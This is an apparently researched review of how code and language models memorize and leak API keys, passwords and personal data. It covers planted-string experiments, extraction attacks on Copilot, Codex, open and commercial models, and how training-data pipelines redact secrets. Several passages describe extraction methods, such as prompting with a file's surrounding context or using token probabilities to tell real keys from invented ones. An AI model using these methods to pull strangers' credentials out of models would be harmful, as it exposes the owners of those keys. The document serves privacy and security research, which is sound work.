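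Models can also forget memorized text as training continues. *The Secret Sharer* recorded exposure throughout training and found that it jumped each time the model trained on the planted code, then tended to fall until the next time. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing with six 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts during only part of training. A model that saw all the copies in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while one that saw them in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw the same copies spread evenly. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found a similar pattern in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Code models memorized and forgot individual snippets before settling on a more stable set.

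Wei and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive data early in training. This is of limited use for passwords and keys, since a developer who knows which files contain them can redact them. It could help with a whole category of data that is likely to contain undetected secrets, such as unscreened code, which a developer would then put early in training rather than save for the final stage.

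### Context in the prompt

A model may reproduce a string after one prompt and not after another. In *Hubble*, this happened with fictional biographies. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data and the prompt included the most surrounding text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens got personal details right almost every time. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt gave only the person's name. The model could produce the random identifier when given the rest of the biography, but continued with a generic statement when given just the name. Someone who already has most of a leaked file is therefore much more likely to recover the key than someone who knows only whose key it is.

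Varied contexts can make a detail easier to extract. Wei and colleagues trained another model on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-parameter version recalled details better than its counterpart trained on exact copies when the prompt contained only a name. These studies didn't test whether the same holds for credentials, but if it does, a key that appears in many different files could be easier to extract than one that appears equally often in copies of the same file.

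Prompting a model with the exact text that came before a secret is not always the best way to extract it. In one test reported in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), another method recovered more than ten times as many distinct personal details. A failed extraction test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not retained a string.

### Keys, passwords and other strings in code models

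Most of the experiments above planted one kind of string at a time or used ordinary prose. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, compared six kinds of sensitive string in program code. The strings were real, but the researchers controlled the fine-tuning. They collected 9,000 Java files from The Stack v2, 1,500 for each kind of string, and fine-tuned six code models on 7,200 of them, going through the files ten times.

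After each pass, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct string. A string was easy to learn if this probability was high and steady, hard if it was low and steady, and ambiguous if it fluctuated. They then removed each string and 50 neighbouring tokens from its file, and counted how often the model's completion contained the missing string. The table gives the number of successes in 1,200 attempts for each kind of string.

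| Model | Keys | Passwords | Email addresses | Names | IP addresses | Usernames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 74 | 90 | 42 | 56 | 170 | 155 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 16 | 28 | 60 | 58 | 31 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26 | 48 | 93 | 85 | 68 | 117 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40 | 52 | 123 | 131 | 77 | 127 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 27 | 30 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 5 | 9 | 26 | 26 | 13 | 45 |
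| Share of all attempts | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 7.5% |

Keys were the hardest to recover, or tied for hardest, in five of the six models, which makes sense because a random string has no pattern to learn. The models gave at least 66% of the keys an average probability below 0.1. But a minority had probabilities above 0.8, making them among the easiest of all the strings to recover. Some of these may also have appeared in other files. Because the keys varied so much, an average rate is a poor guide to the risk for any particular key.

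Yang and colleagues conclude that strings that are easy to learn leak more. The comparison between kinds of strings supports this only loosely. They identify IP addresses as the easiest kind to learn, but these leaked most in only one model, while usernames leaked heavily despite being hard to learn or ambiguous. Larger Qwen models leaked more keys than smaller ones, but larger CodeLlama models did not.

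They also estimate a causal effect, adjusting for features of the code such as its length and complexity. Being hard to learn rather than easy lowered the success rate for keys by 10 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. This result is less informative than it sounds because "easy to learn" means that the model gave the right string a high probability during training, which is close to saying that the model had memorized it. The adjustment also leaves out the number of copies of each string, the most obvious reason one key would be easier to learn than another.

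The published results contain errors, too. The causal estimates for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and CodeLlama-7B are identical to three decimal places for all six kinds of string, as are those for the two largest models. The paper also gives two names for its first model, which produced the highest figures for keys and passwords. It is Stable Code in the text and StarCoder2, a different model, in the table of successes.

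### From planted secrets to deployed models

Random numbers planted in news text lack the context of real keys, which usually appear next to a variable name and the address of a service. This context may help a model recall the key. Yang and colleagues used real code because they considered such context hard to imitate. But using real strings makes it harder to know what the model had already seen. The Stack v2 is a common source of training data for code models, so the model may have learned some of the recovered strings during its original training.

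*TRAP* (2026) uses test data that include student essays in which annotators have marked real names, phone numbers and other details. The researchers split each dataset in half and fine-tune one model on each half. Each model then shows how well the other would have predicted the details in its training half without seeing them. This method keeps the natural context and still provides a comparison, but it can't control how often a detail appears.

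Fine-tuning on a small dataset also exaggerates memorization. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a key typically appeared in one of 7,200 files, and the model trained on that file ten times. The average leaked key in The Stack v3 appears in two places among 58.5 billion files, and developers often pretrain on each file only once. The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' results, because they also fine-tune models on a small set of keys they generated themselves. The high rates in such experiments are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own code, since it could realistically use a few thousand files and train on them several times.

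*Hubble* avoids this problem by planting text during pretraining, but its models are small. Wei and colleagues note that commercial models such as Llama 3 train on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the size of their larger dataset. If only a text's share of the data mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. The WalkScore key that Leon found on 57,029 pages would far exceed that number if it survived text extraction, while a typical key in public code would fall far below it. But the largest models have many times more parameters than *Hubble*'s, and larger models memorize text from fewer copies. These experiments can't show whether the larger dataset or the larger model would have more effect at that scale.

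## Attempts to recover real secrets from released models

Researchers have also run extraction tests on models that companies have released. They give the model code with a secret missing, or a programming task that calls for one, and collect the plausible secrets it outputs. It is difficult to tell which of these the model memorized, and most researchers check by searching GitHub for public copies.

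### Code-completion tools in 2023 and 2024

GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, originally ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public GitHub code. In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) tested Codex with 512 prompts designed to draw out 19 kinds of personal information, from email addresses to passwords. They collected five outputs per prompt, 2,560 in all. They used a statistical filter to discard the outputs that seemed least likely to come from the training data, then searched GitHub for the rest and kept those with 1 to 100 matches. Two of the researchers checked the remaining 124 by hand and confirmed 43 leaks, or 16.8 per 1,000 outputs collected.

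Thirty of the 43 were email addresses, phone numbers or dates of birth. The prompts aimed at secrets produced 625 outputs and only four confirmed leaks, a rate of 6.4 per 1,000. Two were in the group for passwords, PINs and tokens, one was a private key and one was biometric data. One of the passwords seems to be a hash, a scrambled version that a website stores instead of the password itself. A hash doesn't open an account unless somebody can work out the original password.

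Niu and colleagues attribute the low rate for secrets to GitHub's own scanning, which warns developers about exposed keys. The design of the test probably lowered the rate too. They collected only ten tokens per output, and many API keys are longer than that. On three open models, their statistical filter also wrongly discarded between 11% and 28% of the outputs that were in the training data.

Huang and colleagues looked only at keys and similar credentials. They collected 50 public code files for each of 18 kinds of secret, removed the secret from each file, and asked six tools to fill the gap, for a total of 900 prompts per tool. The tools were Copilot, Amazon's CodeWhisperer, the open models Code Llama and Stable Code, and early versions of Gemini and ChatGPT. The tests ran between July 2023 and March 2024, and the versions tested are now old. Copilot produced far more suggestions than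 the others because it offered up to ten per prompt.

| Tool | Suggestions | Plausible secrets | Found on GitHub | Share of plausible secrets | Found per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 7% | 22.2 |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 14% | 2.0 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 | 24% | 2.7 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 | 21% | 1.2 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 | 2% | 0.9 |
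| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 | 4% | 0.4 |

Of the 200 secrets from Copilot, 103 were the ones that the researchers had just removed from the file, and the other 97 came from somewhere else. Some of the 900 files may have been newer than a tool's training data, in which case the tool could not have memorized them. The success rate could therefore be higher for files that a tool did train on.

The researchers also wrote five prompts of their own for each kind of secret. With these, four of the six tools produced no memorized secrets, and Copilot produced eight. This fits the experiments with planted text, in which models recalled details much better when the prompt contained the original context. For Copilot, though, using real files in the prompts mostly increased the number of plausible secrets, and the share of those that appeared on GitHub stayed about the same.

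For ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues tried logging in with only three kinds of key, all for test versions of payment services, where no real money moves. The only two keys that worked were the example keys from Stripe's documentation. Five of the six tools produced one of them and four produced the other, probably because developers copy sample keys like these into many projects.

### Open models and token probabilities

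Nie and colleagues recovered many more secrets, from five open code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They used 200 code files for each of six common kinds of secret and had each model complete every file once. Of the 6,000 completions, 1,076 (17.9%) contained a "real" secret by their loose definition, which required either a successful login or a GitHub match. CodeLlama-13B produced the most (358) and StableCode-3B the fewest (95).

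The number of real secrets recovered depended heavily on the method used to choose among the models' possible outputs. With the same models and files, the study's re-creation of the method of Huang and colleagues recovered 230, while a standard search for the most probable continuation recovered 845. The study's own method, which also used the pattern of token probabilities, raised the total to 1,076. The models had memorized the same keys in every test, so the differences came from the method.

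In a comparison of 311 real keys and 311 apparently invented ones that StarCoder2-15B had output, tokens in the real keys had higher probabilities and generally a larger lead over the next most likely token. Real keys also tended to consist of fewer, longer tokens, while the model often produced invented ones a single character at a time. A simple classifier based on these differences also worked on other models, labelling between 71% and 96% of tokens correctly, depending on the model.

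The classifier's worst result was on DeepSeek-Coder, where fewer than half of the tokens it labelled as real belonged to real keys. Nie and colleagues traced this to a sample key that DeepSeek-Coder had memorized. The classifier was arguably right about that key, which came from the training data but had only ever been an example. High probabilities are good evidence that a model has memorized a string, but they can't show that the string was ever a working key.

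Sample keys may also have inflated the total of 1,076. The largest group of real secrets was Stripe test keys, the same kind as the two documentation keys Huang and colleagues found. Those keys pass a login test, and Nie and colleagues counted any key that passed one. They describe removing usage examples only from the keys they confirmed by searching. The total also adds up the results for five models, so a key that all five had memorized could count five times.

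The rate was much lower for other kinds of secret. In a further test with eight kinds and 100 files for each, the same five models produced 81 real secrets in 4,000 completions, or 2.0%. More than half were Stripe keys for live payments. The models also output 101 plausible GitHub access tokens, but the researchers could not confirm that any were real.

### Tests published in 2026

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, tested five more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They gave the models programming tasks that called for realistic personal data. For each model they planned 6,000 requests, including 2,800 in a category they call "secret". They used a language model to screen out obvious placeholders, then searched GitHub and kept strings with 1 to 100 matches. Two researchers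 checked how the matching code used each string. The team didn't try to log in with any of the strings.

The reported rate for the secret category is 11.78 confirmed items per 1,000 requests. This category is broader than its name suggests, because it includes usernames, credit card numbers and biometric data. Usernames alone make up about half of the confirmed items. The figure is an unweighted average of the rates for six kinds of item, so a kind with 200 requests counts as much as one with 800.

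The rate for passwords, PINs and secret keys alone is similar to the broader rate. The detailed results for these add up to 90 confirmed items in 8,000 planned requests, or about 11 per 1,000. Excluding requests that the models refused, the rate is about 19 per 1,000. Both figures are rough because the published tables contain errors. For example, they list 400 planned requests per model for secret keys, but 587 accepted ones for GPT-4.1.

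Some of the confirmed items may not be memorized secrets. The researchers put sample values in their prompts to encourage realistic output, including pieces of leaks confirmed in earlier runs. A model could have copied a sample value, and their procedure doesn't check for this. A short password or username, unlike a long random key, can also match something on GitHub by coincidence.

For comparison, Ge and colleagues re-created the method of Niu and colleagues, presumably on the same five models. It produced seven confirmed items in 1,150 outputs in the secret category, or 6.1 per 1,000, close to the 6.4 that the original study found for Codex. With only seven items in one test and four in the other, the results are weak evidence about the trend, but there is no sign in them that newer models have stopped repeating secrets.

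Zhao and colleagues published two very different results in September 2026. One came from a controlled experiment in which they fine-tuned three open models on code containing 100 keys for each of five services, then queried the models with altered versions of that code. They knew which keys each model had trained on, so they didn't have to rely on GitHub. The table shows how many of each service's 100 keys they recovered by asking for the most likely completion.

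| Fine-tuned model | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI | OpenRouter | Stripe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 50 | 55 | 4 | 28 | 3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 37 | 51 | 10 | 36 | 16 | 30.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 48 | 59 | 14 | 44 | 56 | 44.2 |

The paper's own method raised the averages to between 35 and 49. The differences between services are much larger than that improvement. The format of the keys may be part of the reason, since OpenAI's were hard to recover from all three models. But format can't explain why one model produced 3 Stripe keys and another produced 56.

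Even these models generated mostly fake keys. When Zhao and colleagues used their own method with lightly altered code, only about 24% of the plausible Google keys and about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys were real. The models had certainly trained on real keys for both services, so generating many plausible keys is poor evidence of how many a model has memorized.

These rates, like those from other fine-tuning experiments, can't show how many keys a commercial model has memorized from the web. *Unmasking the Secret Code* similarly warns that its artificial codes don't directly measure the risk for real private records.

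Zhao and colleagues also tested three deployed systems. Qwen3-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, output two DeepSeek keys and one Google key. OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 output one DeepSeek key, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 output two. Searches of GitHub found public copies of all six. The researchers didn't try using the keys, so nobody has shown that they ever worked.

These six keys are fairly good evidence that recent commercial models can still repeat keys from public code. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers present them as representative examples and don't say in the main text how many attempts they made. Five of the six were for DeepSeek's service. The models may have memorized several developers' private keys, or just a few examples that many tutorials share. The researchers describe the result as an operational security risk, which would be more convincing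 if at least one key had turned out to be live.

None of the tests described here covers the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

### Why there is no single memorization rate

The table puts the main results on a common scale of confirmed items per 1,000. The unit differs from row to row.

| Study | Models | Attempts | Confirmation | Confirmed | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
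| Niu and colleagues, secret category | Codex | 625 outputs | GitHub search, then manual check | 4 | 6 outputs |
| Huang and colleagues | Copilot | 8,127 suggestions, 2,702 of them plausible | GitHub search | 200 | 25 suggestions, or 74 plausible secrets |
| Nie and colleagues, six common kinds | Five open models | 6,000 completions | Login or GitHub search | 1,076 | 179 completions |
| Nie and colleagues, eight other kinds | The same five | 4,000 completions | Login or GitHub search | 81 | 20 completions |
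| Ge and colleagues, secret category | Five commercial and open models | 14,000 planned requests | GitHub search, then manual check | About 200 | 12 requests (average of six kinds) |
| Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuned models | Three open models | 100 known keys for each of five services | Comparison with the training keys | 28 to 44 per 100 | 280 to 442 training keys |
| Zhao and colleagues, deployed systems | Three | Not stated | GitHub search | 6 | Unknown |

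The rates range from 6 to 442 per 1,000, and much of the difference comes from the choice of denominator. Copilot's 7% is a share of plausible secrets, not of all its suggestions (2.5% of which contained a memorized secret) or of the keys in its training data. Changing the denominator can reverse a comparison. The share of plausible secrets that were on GitHub was more than three times as high for Code Llama as for Copilot, but Copilot output about eight times as many such secrets per prompt.

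A true memorization rate would be the share of secrets in the training data that a model can output. To calculate it, researchers would need a list of those secrets. Of these studies, only the controlled experiment by Zhao and colleagues has such a list, and the list covers keys they added themselves.

Even with a complete list of the secrets in a model's training data, the share recovered would depend on how hard someone tried. Research on other personal data shows how much effort matters. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) tested 2,000 personal details from the Pile, a public training collection. The best single setup recovered 22% of them. Counting a detail as recovered if any of several model sizes produced it raised the figure to 31%, and combining versions of a model saved at different points in training raised it to 33%. *PII-Scope* (2024) found that repeated, adaptive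 querying could recover up to five times as many email addresses as a single query.

The rate also depends on which kinds of secret are tested. With the same method and models, Nie and colleagues got a rate nine times higher for six common kinds of secret than for eight others. A different mix of secrets would have produced a different average, even with no change in what the models had memorized.

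None of these tests measures how often a coding assistant suggests another person's live key during ordinary work, because the researchers designed their prompts to elicit secrets or personal data. The rate in ordinary use is presumably lower, since most programming requests don't call for a key. A company choosing a coding assistant may care more about that rate, while someone whose key has leaked wants to know the chance that a determined stranger could get it out of a model.

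### What a GitHub search can't confirm

A GitHub search can confirm only keys that are still public. This is a serious weakness because these are often the keys whose memorization by a model adds the least harm. Anyone who wants a Google key can already search GitHub for strings in the right format.

A model's memory of a secret matters more once the public copy is gone. Suppose a developer publishes a database password, notices a year later and deletes the file, but never changes the password. Strangers can no longer find it by searching, but a model trained in the meantime may still output it. In a test that relies on searching GitHub, this password would look the same as an invented one, so the researchers would not count it, even though it is the most dangerous kind of result.

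The researchers acknowledge that they miss deleted secrets. Niu and colleagues write that without the training data they can't tell whether a model invented a string or learned it from a file that has since disappeared. Nie and colleagues point out that the problem is worse for older models, because owners have had more time to delete the keys those models were trained on. This also makes the risk hard to track over time, because a newer model could have a higher confirmed rate only because more of its training data is still online.

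Nobody knows how many secrets the searches missed. Copilot produced 2,502 plausible secrets that Huang and colleagues couldn't find on GitHub. Most were probably invented, judging by how often the fine-tuned models made keys up. If 5% were deleted keys, Copilot would have output about 125 memorized secrets beyond the 200 confirmed ones.

GitHub's code search misses some secrets that are still public. It doesn't cover old versions of files, which anyone can read by downloading a project's full history, or keys that a model learned from ordinary web pages. It also rejects some search patterns because they take too much computing power. Huang and colleagues give Mailchimp keys as an example, and their 18 kinds of secret don't include them. Yet Mailchimp accounted for more live secrets than any other service in Leon's scan of Common Crawl.

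Niu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both use the limit of 100 matches, which creates another gap. They reason that a string in hundreds of files is probably a placeholder or an example. That is usually sensible, but models memorize repeated strings most readily. A real key that hundreds of people copied along with a popular project would be among the easiest to extract, and the limit would exclude it.

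For these reasons, the researchers call their counts lower bounds. Deleted keys do lead to undercounting, but searches can also produce false confirmations. A match may be a sample key, or a short password that matches by coincidence. The public copy may also come from a model. If a coding tool generates the same fake key for many users and one of them publishes the code, a later search will find it.

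A login test can catch some secrets that a search misses. If a long key works, the model almost certainly didn't invent it, even if no public copy still exists. Nie and colleagues tried logging in before they searched GitHub, so their method could have counted a working key whose public copy had been deleted. It's unclear whether they found any such keys, because their published totals don't separate keys that passed a login from those found only by searching. Login tests also miss cancelled keys, and they involve trying strangers' credentials, which is why the other researchers avoided them or tried only practice keys.

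With open models, token probabilities could help identify real keys that have since been deleted. If a model gives consistently high probabilities to a random-looking key that no search can find, the key may well be one of these. Nie and colleagues classed any such keys as invented, which may explain some of the high probabilities in that group. If so, they also trained their classifier to reject some real keys that a search can't confirm.

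The most reliable check is to search the training data, which is possible for some open models. Niu and colleagues did this when they tested their statistical filter on StarCoder, whose training data is public. Researchers could do the same for secrets by listing the keys in a public dataset, testing how many of them a model trained on it can output, and noting which ones have since disappeared from GitHub. This would measure the memorization rate of at least one released model and show how many memorized keys a GitHub search misses.

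## How developers and hosting sites clean training data

The best time to remove a secret is before training, while the developer can still search the data and delete any secrets found. Most evidence about which developers do this comes from their own technical reports, which describe the cleaning steps but rarely measure how many secrets remain.

Most of these steps target personally identifiable information (PII), details that identify a person, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Only some developers count keys and passwords as PII, so a developer who reports removing PII may not have looked for them.

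### SantaCoder's pattern matching

The most detailed accounts come from BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. BigCode assembled The Stack and has trained three generations of code models: SantaCoder, StarCoder and StarCoder2.

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) cleaned the Python, Java and JavaScript files in The Stack. They looked for keys with detect-secrets, an open-source secret scanner made up of many plugins. Some plugins match a fixed format, such as that of a GitHub token, and others flag any string with high entropy. The team switched off the plugins that react to words like "password" because they were finding the words rather than actual keys.

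Entropy plugins also flag many harmless strings, so the team added exceptions. The pipeline skipped likely identifiers and anything that a "gibberish detector" classified as readable, such as a file path. Hashes, which are strings that programs compute from data to identify it, were harder to exclude because they look just like keys. The team checked the length of each string and looked for nearby words such as "sha", "md5" or "hash". If the number of such words in a file was more than 2% of its number of lines, the pipeline removed no keys from that file.

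Under that last exception, a 100-line login script that mentions hashing on three lines would keep every key in it, and login scripts are an obvious place to find credentials. The team wanted to avoid corrupting files, but learning a particular hash is of little use to a model, so replacing a few hashes by mistake seems less harmful than leaving keys in the data.

SantaCoder's developers left passwords, names and usernames for later work. Their pipeline changed about 3.3 million of 63.9 million files, or 5%. They report finding about 8.5 million "secrets", but that total includes email and IP addresses, so it is a poor guide to the number of keys.

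### StarCoder's trained detector

For the next model, described in *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on hand-labelled examples. They hired 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 code files of about 50 lines each. Keys are rare, so the team took more than half of the files from those in which detect-secrets or a simple pattern had already found something. It picked the rest at random to avoid biasing the labels towards what those tools could find.

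The workers marked 22,950 items, of which more than two thirds were names or email addresses and only 4% were passwords (598) or keys (308). *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector as "trained on 22,950 secrets", but the training portion of the data contained 390 passwords and 171 keys. The card also gives the detector an accuracy score of 90%, which the detector reached for names, email addresses and IP addresses but not for keys or passwords.

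Because examples were scarce, the team had two earlier models label another 18,000 files. These models raised many false alarms, so the team kept a suspected key or password only if a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" appeared in the 100 characters before it. The finished detector, StarPII, may therefore be weaker at spotting secrets without such a word before them.

A few fixed rules then overrode the detector. The pipeline ignored any secret shorter than four characters, and any key that was shorter than nine characters or looked readable. It replaced each of the rest with a placeholder for its type.

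StarPII searched source code, notebooks and commits for all of these types. It searched only for names in GitHub issues, the threads where people report bugs. The team had already used patterns to find keys, email addresses and IP addresses there, but had no pattern for passwords, so a password that someone pasted into a bug report would have stayed in the training data.

Cleaning the data took far less computing than training the model. Running the detector over 815 gigabytes of data took 800 GPU-hours, about 0.25% of the 320,256 used to train the base model. Hughes and colleagues report that the labelling cost $39,000.

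### StarCoder2's settings for each source

BigCode reused StarPII without changes for StarCoder2 in 2024, but applied it differently to each source.

| Source | What BigCode redacted |
|---|---|
| Source code, notebooks, pull requests, issues and Stack Overflow | Names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, keys and passwords |
| Software documentation and web pages about mathematics | Names, email addresses and keys |
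| arXiv papers | Email addresses |
| Wikipedia and small sets of maths and coding problems | Nothing |

This covered passwords in issues but not those in documentation, many of which are probably samples or factory defaults. BigCode stripped the comments from the LaTeX source of arXiv papers as a formatting step. This may have helped more than the redaction, because comments were the main place where Dubniczky and colleagues searched for leaked passwords.

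### One file through the pipeline

Suppose a small online shop accidentally publishes its server settings in a 20-line YAML file, a plain-text format that many programs use for configuration. The file would first have to pass StarCoder's general filters, which kept YAML files that had 50 to 5,000 characters, more than half of them letters, and no very long lines. The filters would have removed a settings file over 5,000 characters, along with its secrets. The developers also gave the remaining YAML files only about a quarter of their natural weight in training, so the model would have trained on the shop's file less often, or perhaps not at all.

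The table shows what would happen to the contents if the file passed. It assumes that StarPII recognizes every item of a type it was trained to find, which is optimistic.

| Item in the file | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Author's full name and email address | Replaced | StarPII looks for both |
| Public IP address of the database | Replaced with an invented private address | StarPII looks for IP addresses |
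| Database username | Kept | The detector was poor at usernames, so the team left them alone |
| Database password of 14 characters | Replaced | StarPII looks for passwords |
| Payment key of 32 random characters | Replaced | Long and unreadable enough to count as a key |
| Admin key made of four English words | Kept | The gibberish check rejects readable keys |
| Parcel-service key of eight characters | Kept | Shorter than nine characters |
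| Secret account ID | Kept | The workers labelled IDs too unreliably to train on |
| Four-digit code for the stockroom door | Probably kept | Long enough, but door codes were not a labelled type |
| Three-digit alarm code | Kept | Shorter than four characters |

The model would then train on the cleaned file, including at least two working keys. SantaCoder's older rules would have done worse if the same settings had been in a 20-line Python file. The password would have stayed because the pipeline didn't search for passwords. A single comment about hashing would have kept the payment key in the file too, since one line in 20 is 5%, well over the 2% threshold.

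### Open projects since 2025

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, recommends a procedure much like StarCoder's: label a sample of code, train a detector on it, then scan all the code and mask what the detector finds. The survey also warns that no detector is perfect. Many newer open projects describe a simpler method designed to protect personal data.

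*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, uses patterns to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. *The German Commons* (2025) also replaces credit card numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses. It uses Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data. Neither list includes keys or passwords. Removing web addresses should remove some secrets by accident, such as the Slack webhooks that Leon found in Common Crawl.

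*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model, describes patterns for detecting email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers. The developers didn't apply them to code or mathematics, where they often match the wrong text. That decision is sensible for these patterns, but it exempts the data most likely to contain keys.

Apertus has some protection, because much of its code comes from StarCoderData, a version of The Stack that BigCode had already cleaned with StarPII. *EngGPT2* (2026) also relies on BigCode's cleaning of StarCoderData. StarPII's gaps therefore affect both models' training data, which includes unredacted passwords if the developers used StarCoderData's GitHub issues.

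Other projects start from less carefully cleaned code. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, takes its code from Stack-Edu, a selection of educational files from The Stack v2. Selecting for educational value doesn't reliably remove secrets. Ayrey found thousands of live keys in an educational subset of The Stack, possibly Stack-Edu.

SK Telecom, a South Korean company, cleans only the data it collects itself. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers with placeholders. The company leaves public datasets as they are, on the grounds that "their publishers already apply their own PII handling".

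This argument is weak, at least for secrets. One of those datasets was the second version of NVIDIA's code collection. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes the first version as a set of "code references", and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3* supplies metadata about raw source files, such as the repository and path, but not the files themselves. If the second version worked the same way, SK Telecom had to fetch the files separately, and they may never have been cleaned.

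Images and audio can also contain passwords and keys. A screenshot of a terminal or settings page, for example, can show a key. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends the Swiss model to both images and audio, and mostly relies on whatever filtering the datasets' publishers had done.

### Secrets in NVIDIA's code data

NVIDIA's *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes stricter handling of secrets than these projects use. It covers midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, for models that will work as coding agents. The developers drop every repository that contains a server-side secret, such as a cloud key. They redact client-side keys, which are common in mobile apps and websites, and keep the rest of the repository.

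The distinction makes sense, because dropping every project with a client-side key would lose a lot of useful code. Redacting those keys is also wise, given that Google turned supposedly harmless map keys into keys for Gemini.

The recipe also covers two sources that many pipelines ignore. It removes secrets from the full histories of 6,550 repositories, which can contain keys that a programmer later deleted, and redacts secrets in the logs from building and testing software. The developers don't name the tool they used or say how many repositories they dropped, so readers can't tell how strict the filter was.

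This cleaning may also come too late for some keys. The midtraining repositories came from the collection that NVIDIA assembled to pretrain its Nemotron 3 models. If the base model had already trained on a repository, dropping it from a later stage would not remove what the model had learned. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the released Super model was first distilled from a larger Nemotron 3 model, meaning that it learned to imitate that model's outputs, and only then went through a midtraining stage for software engineering.

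NVIDIA's descriptions of its pretraining data are less reassuring. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, which covers an earlier model, describes checking licences, removing duplicates and filtering code for quality, but lists no search for secrets. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a newer set of web pages about programming, totalling 428 billion tokens. A language model cleaned these pages, with the aim of strictly preserving code snippets and configuration blocks. Preserving them improves the training data, but it also makes a key left in a sample configuration more likely to survive than it would be with a cruder tool.

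### Dropping or redacting

Developers disagree about what to do with a document that contains a secret. SK Telecom replaces personal details so that the rest of the document stays usable. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, rejects the whole sample. Its developers argue that a model trained on code with a redacted key still learns to write keys into code.

They may be right, though they cite no experiment. A model trained on placeholders might learn to write placeholders, which would be an improvement. Rejecting samples also makes false alarms much more harmful, because removing a harmless hash loses almost nothing, while discarding the whole file every time would waste a lot of good code. CuratorKIT finds secrets with detect-secrets, and in BigCode's tests fewer than 4% of the strings that this tool flagged as keys were real keys.

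Dropping files that contain credentials makes more sense for a small fine-tuning set, since the model may go through the set several times and memorize more of it. For pretraining on billions of files, redacting the credentials and dropping only files that contain little else seems the better default.

The table compares the projects whose developers describe their own cleaning step. The last column covers only checks they report alongside it.

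| Project | Are keys or passwords named? | Tool | Reported check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SantaCoder* | Keys only | detect-secrets | Test on 400 labelled files |
| *StarCoder* | Both | StarPII, with patterns for issues | Test on 4,000 labelled examples |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | Neither | Patterns | None |
| *The German Commons* | Neither | Patterns and Presidio | None |
| *Apertus* | Neither | Patterns, not used on code | None |
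| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | Neither | In-house rules | Review for false positives |
| *CuratorKIT* | Keys and other credentials | detect-secrets | None |
| *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* | Keys | Not named | None |

Even BigCode tested only its detector, not the finished dataset. A proper audit would scan the cleaned data with a different tool, try the keys it found and publish how many still worked. Ayrey did this for public datasets as an outsider, but outsiders can't audit data that a developer keeps private.

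### What the closed developers disclose

The largest American developers disclose less than the open projects. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes filtering to reduce personal information in training data. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, mentions deduplication and classification as cleaning methods. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes removing websites likely to contain large amounts of personal information.

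None of these descriptions mentions keys or passwords. The companies may well scan for them, since they employ large security teams and the tools are free, but a general statement about personal information is no evidence that they do. Newer models have also replaced the ones these documents cover.

### Chats and coding sessions

Private conversations need more careful cleaning than public code, because a secret in them may never have been public. When Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on consumer chats and Claude Code sessions if users allowed it, the company said it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. It didn't say how many credentials the tools miss, so users have no good way to judge the risk of leaving a password in a session and can only assume that the filter sometimes fails.

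Researchers have been more specific about their own releases. *SWE-chat* removed credentials and ran Presidio over every user prompt and assistant response to remove personal details. It also left out images that users had attached, which avoids the problem of secrets in screenshots. The paper's description of the personal-data step does not include tool output, which is where a key appears when an agent opens a settings file.

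NVIDIA's midtraining recipe reduces this risk as a side effect. Its developers train on 39.4 billion tokens of agent sessions, but only on the agent's own turns. The model can read a command's output as context but isn't trained to predict it. The developers chose this because training on tool output lowered the score on a test of fixing software bugs from 37.8% to 27.5%.

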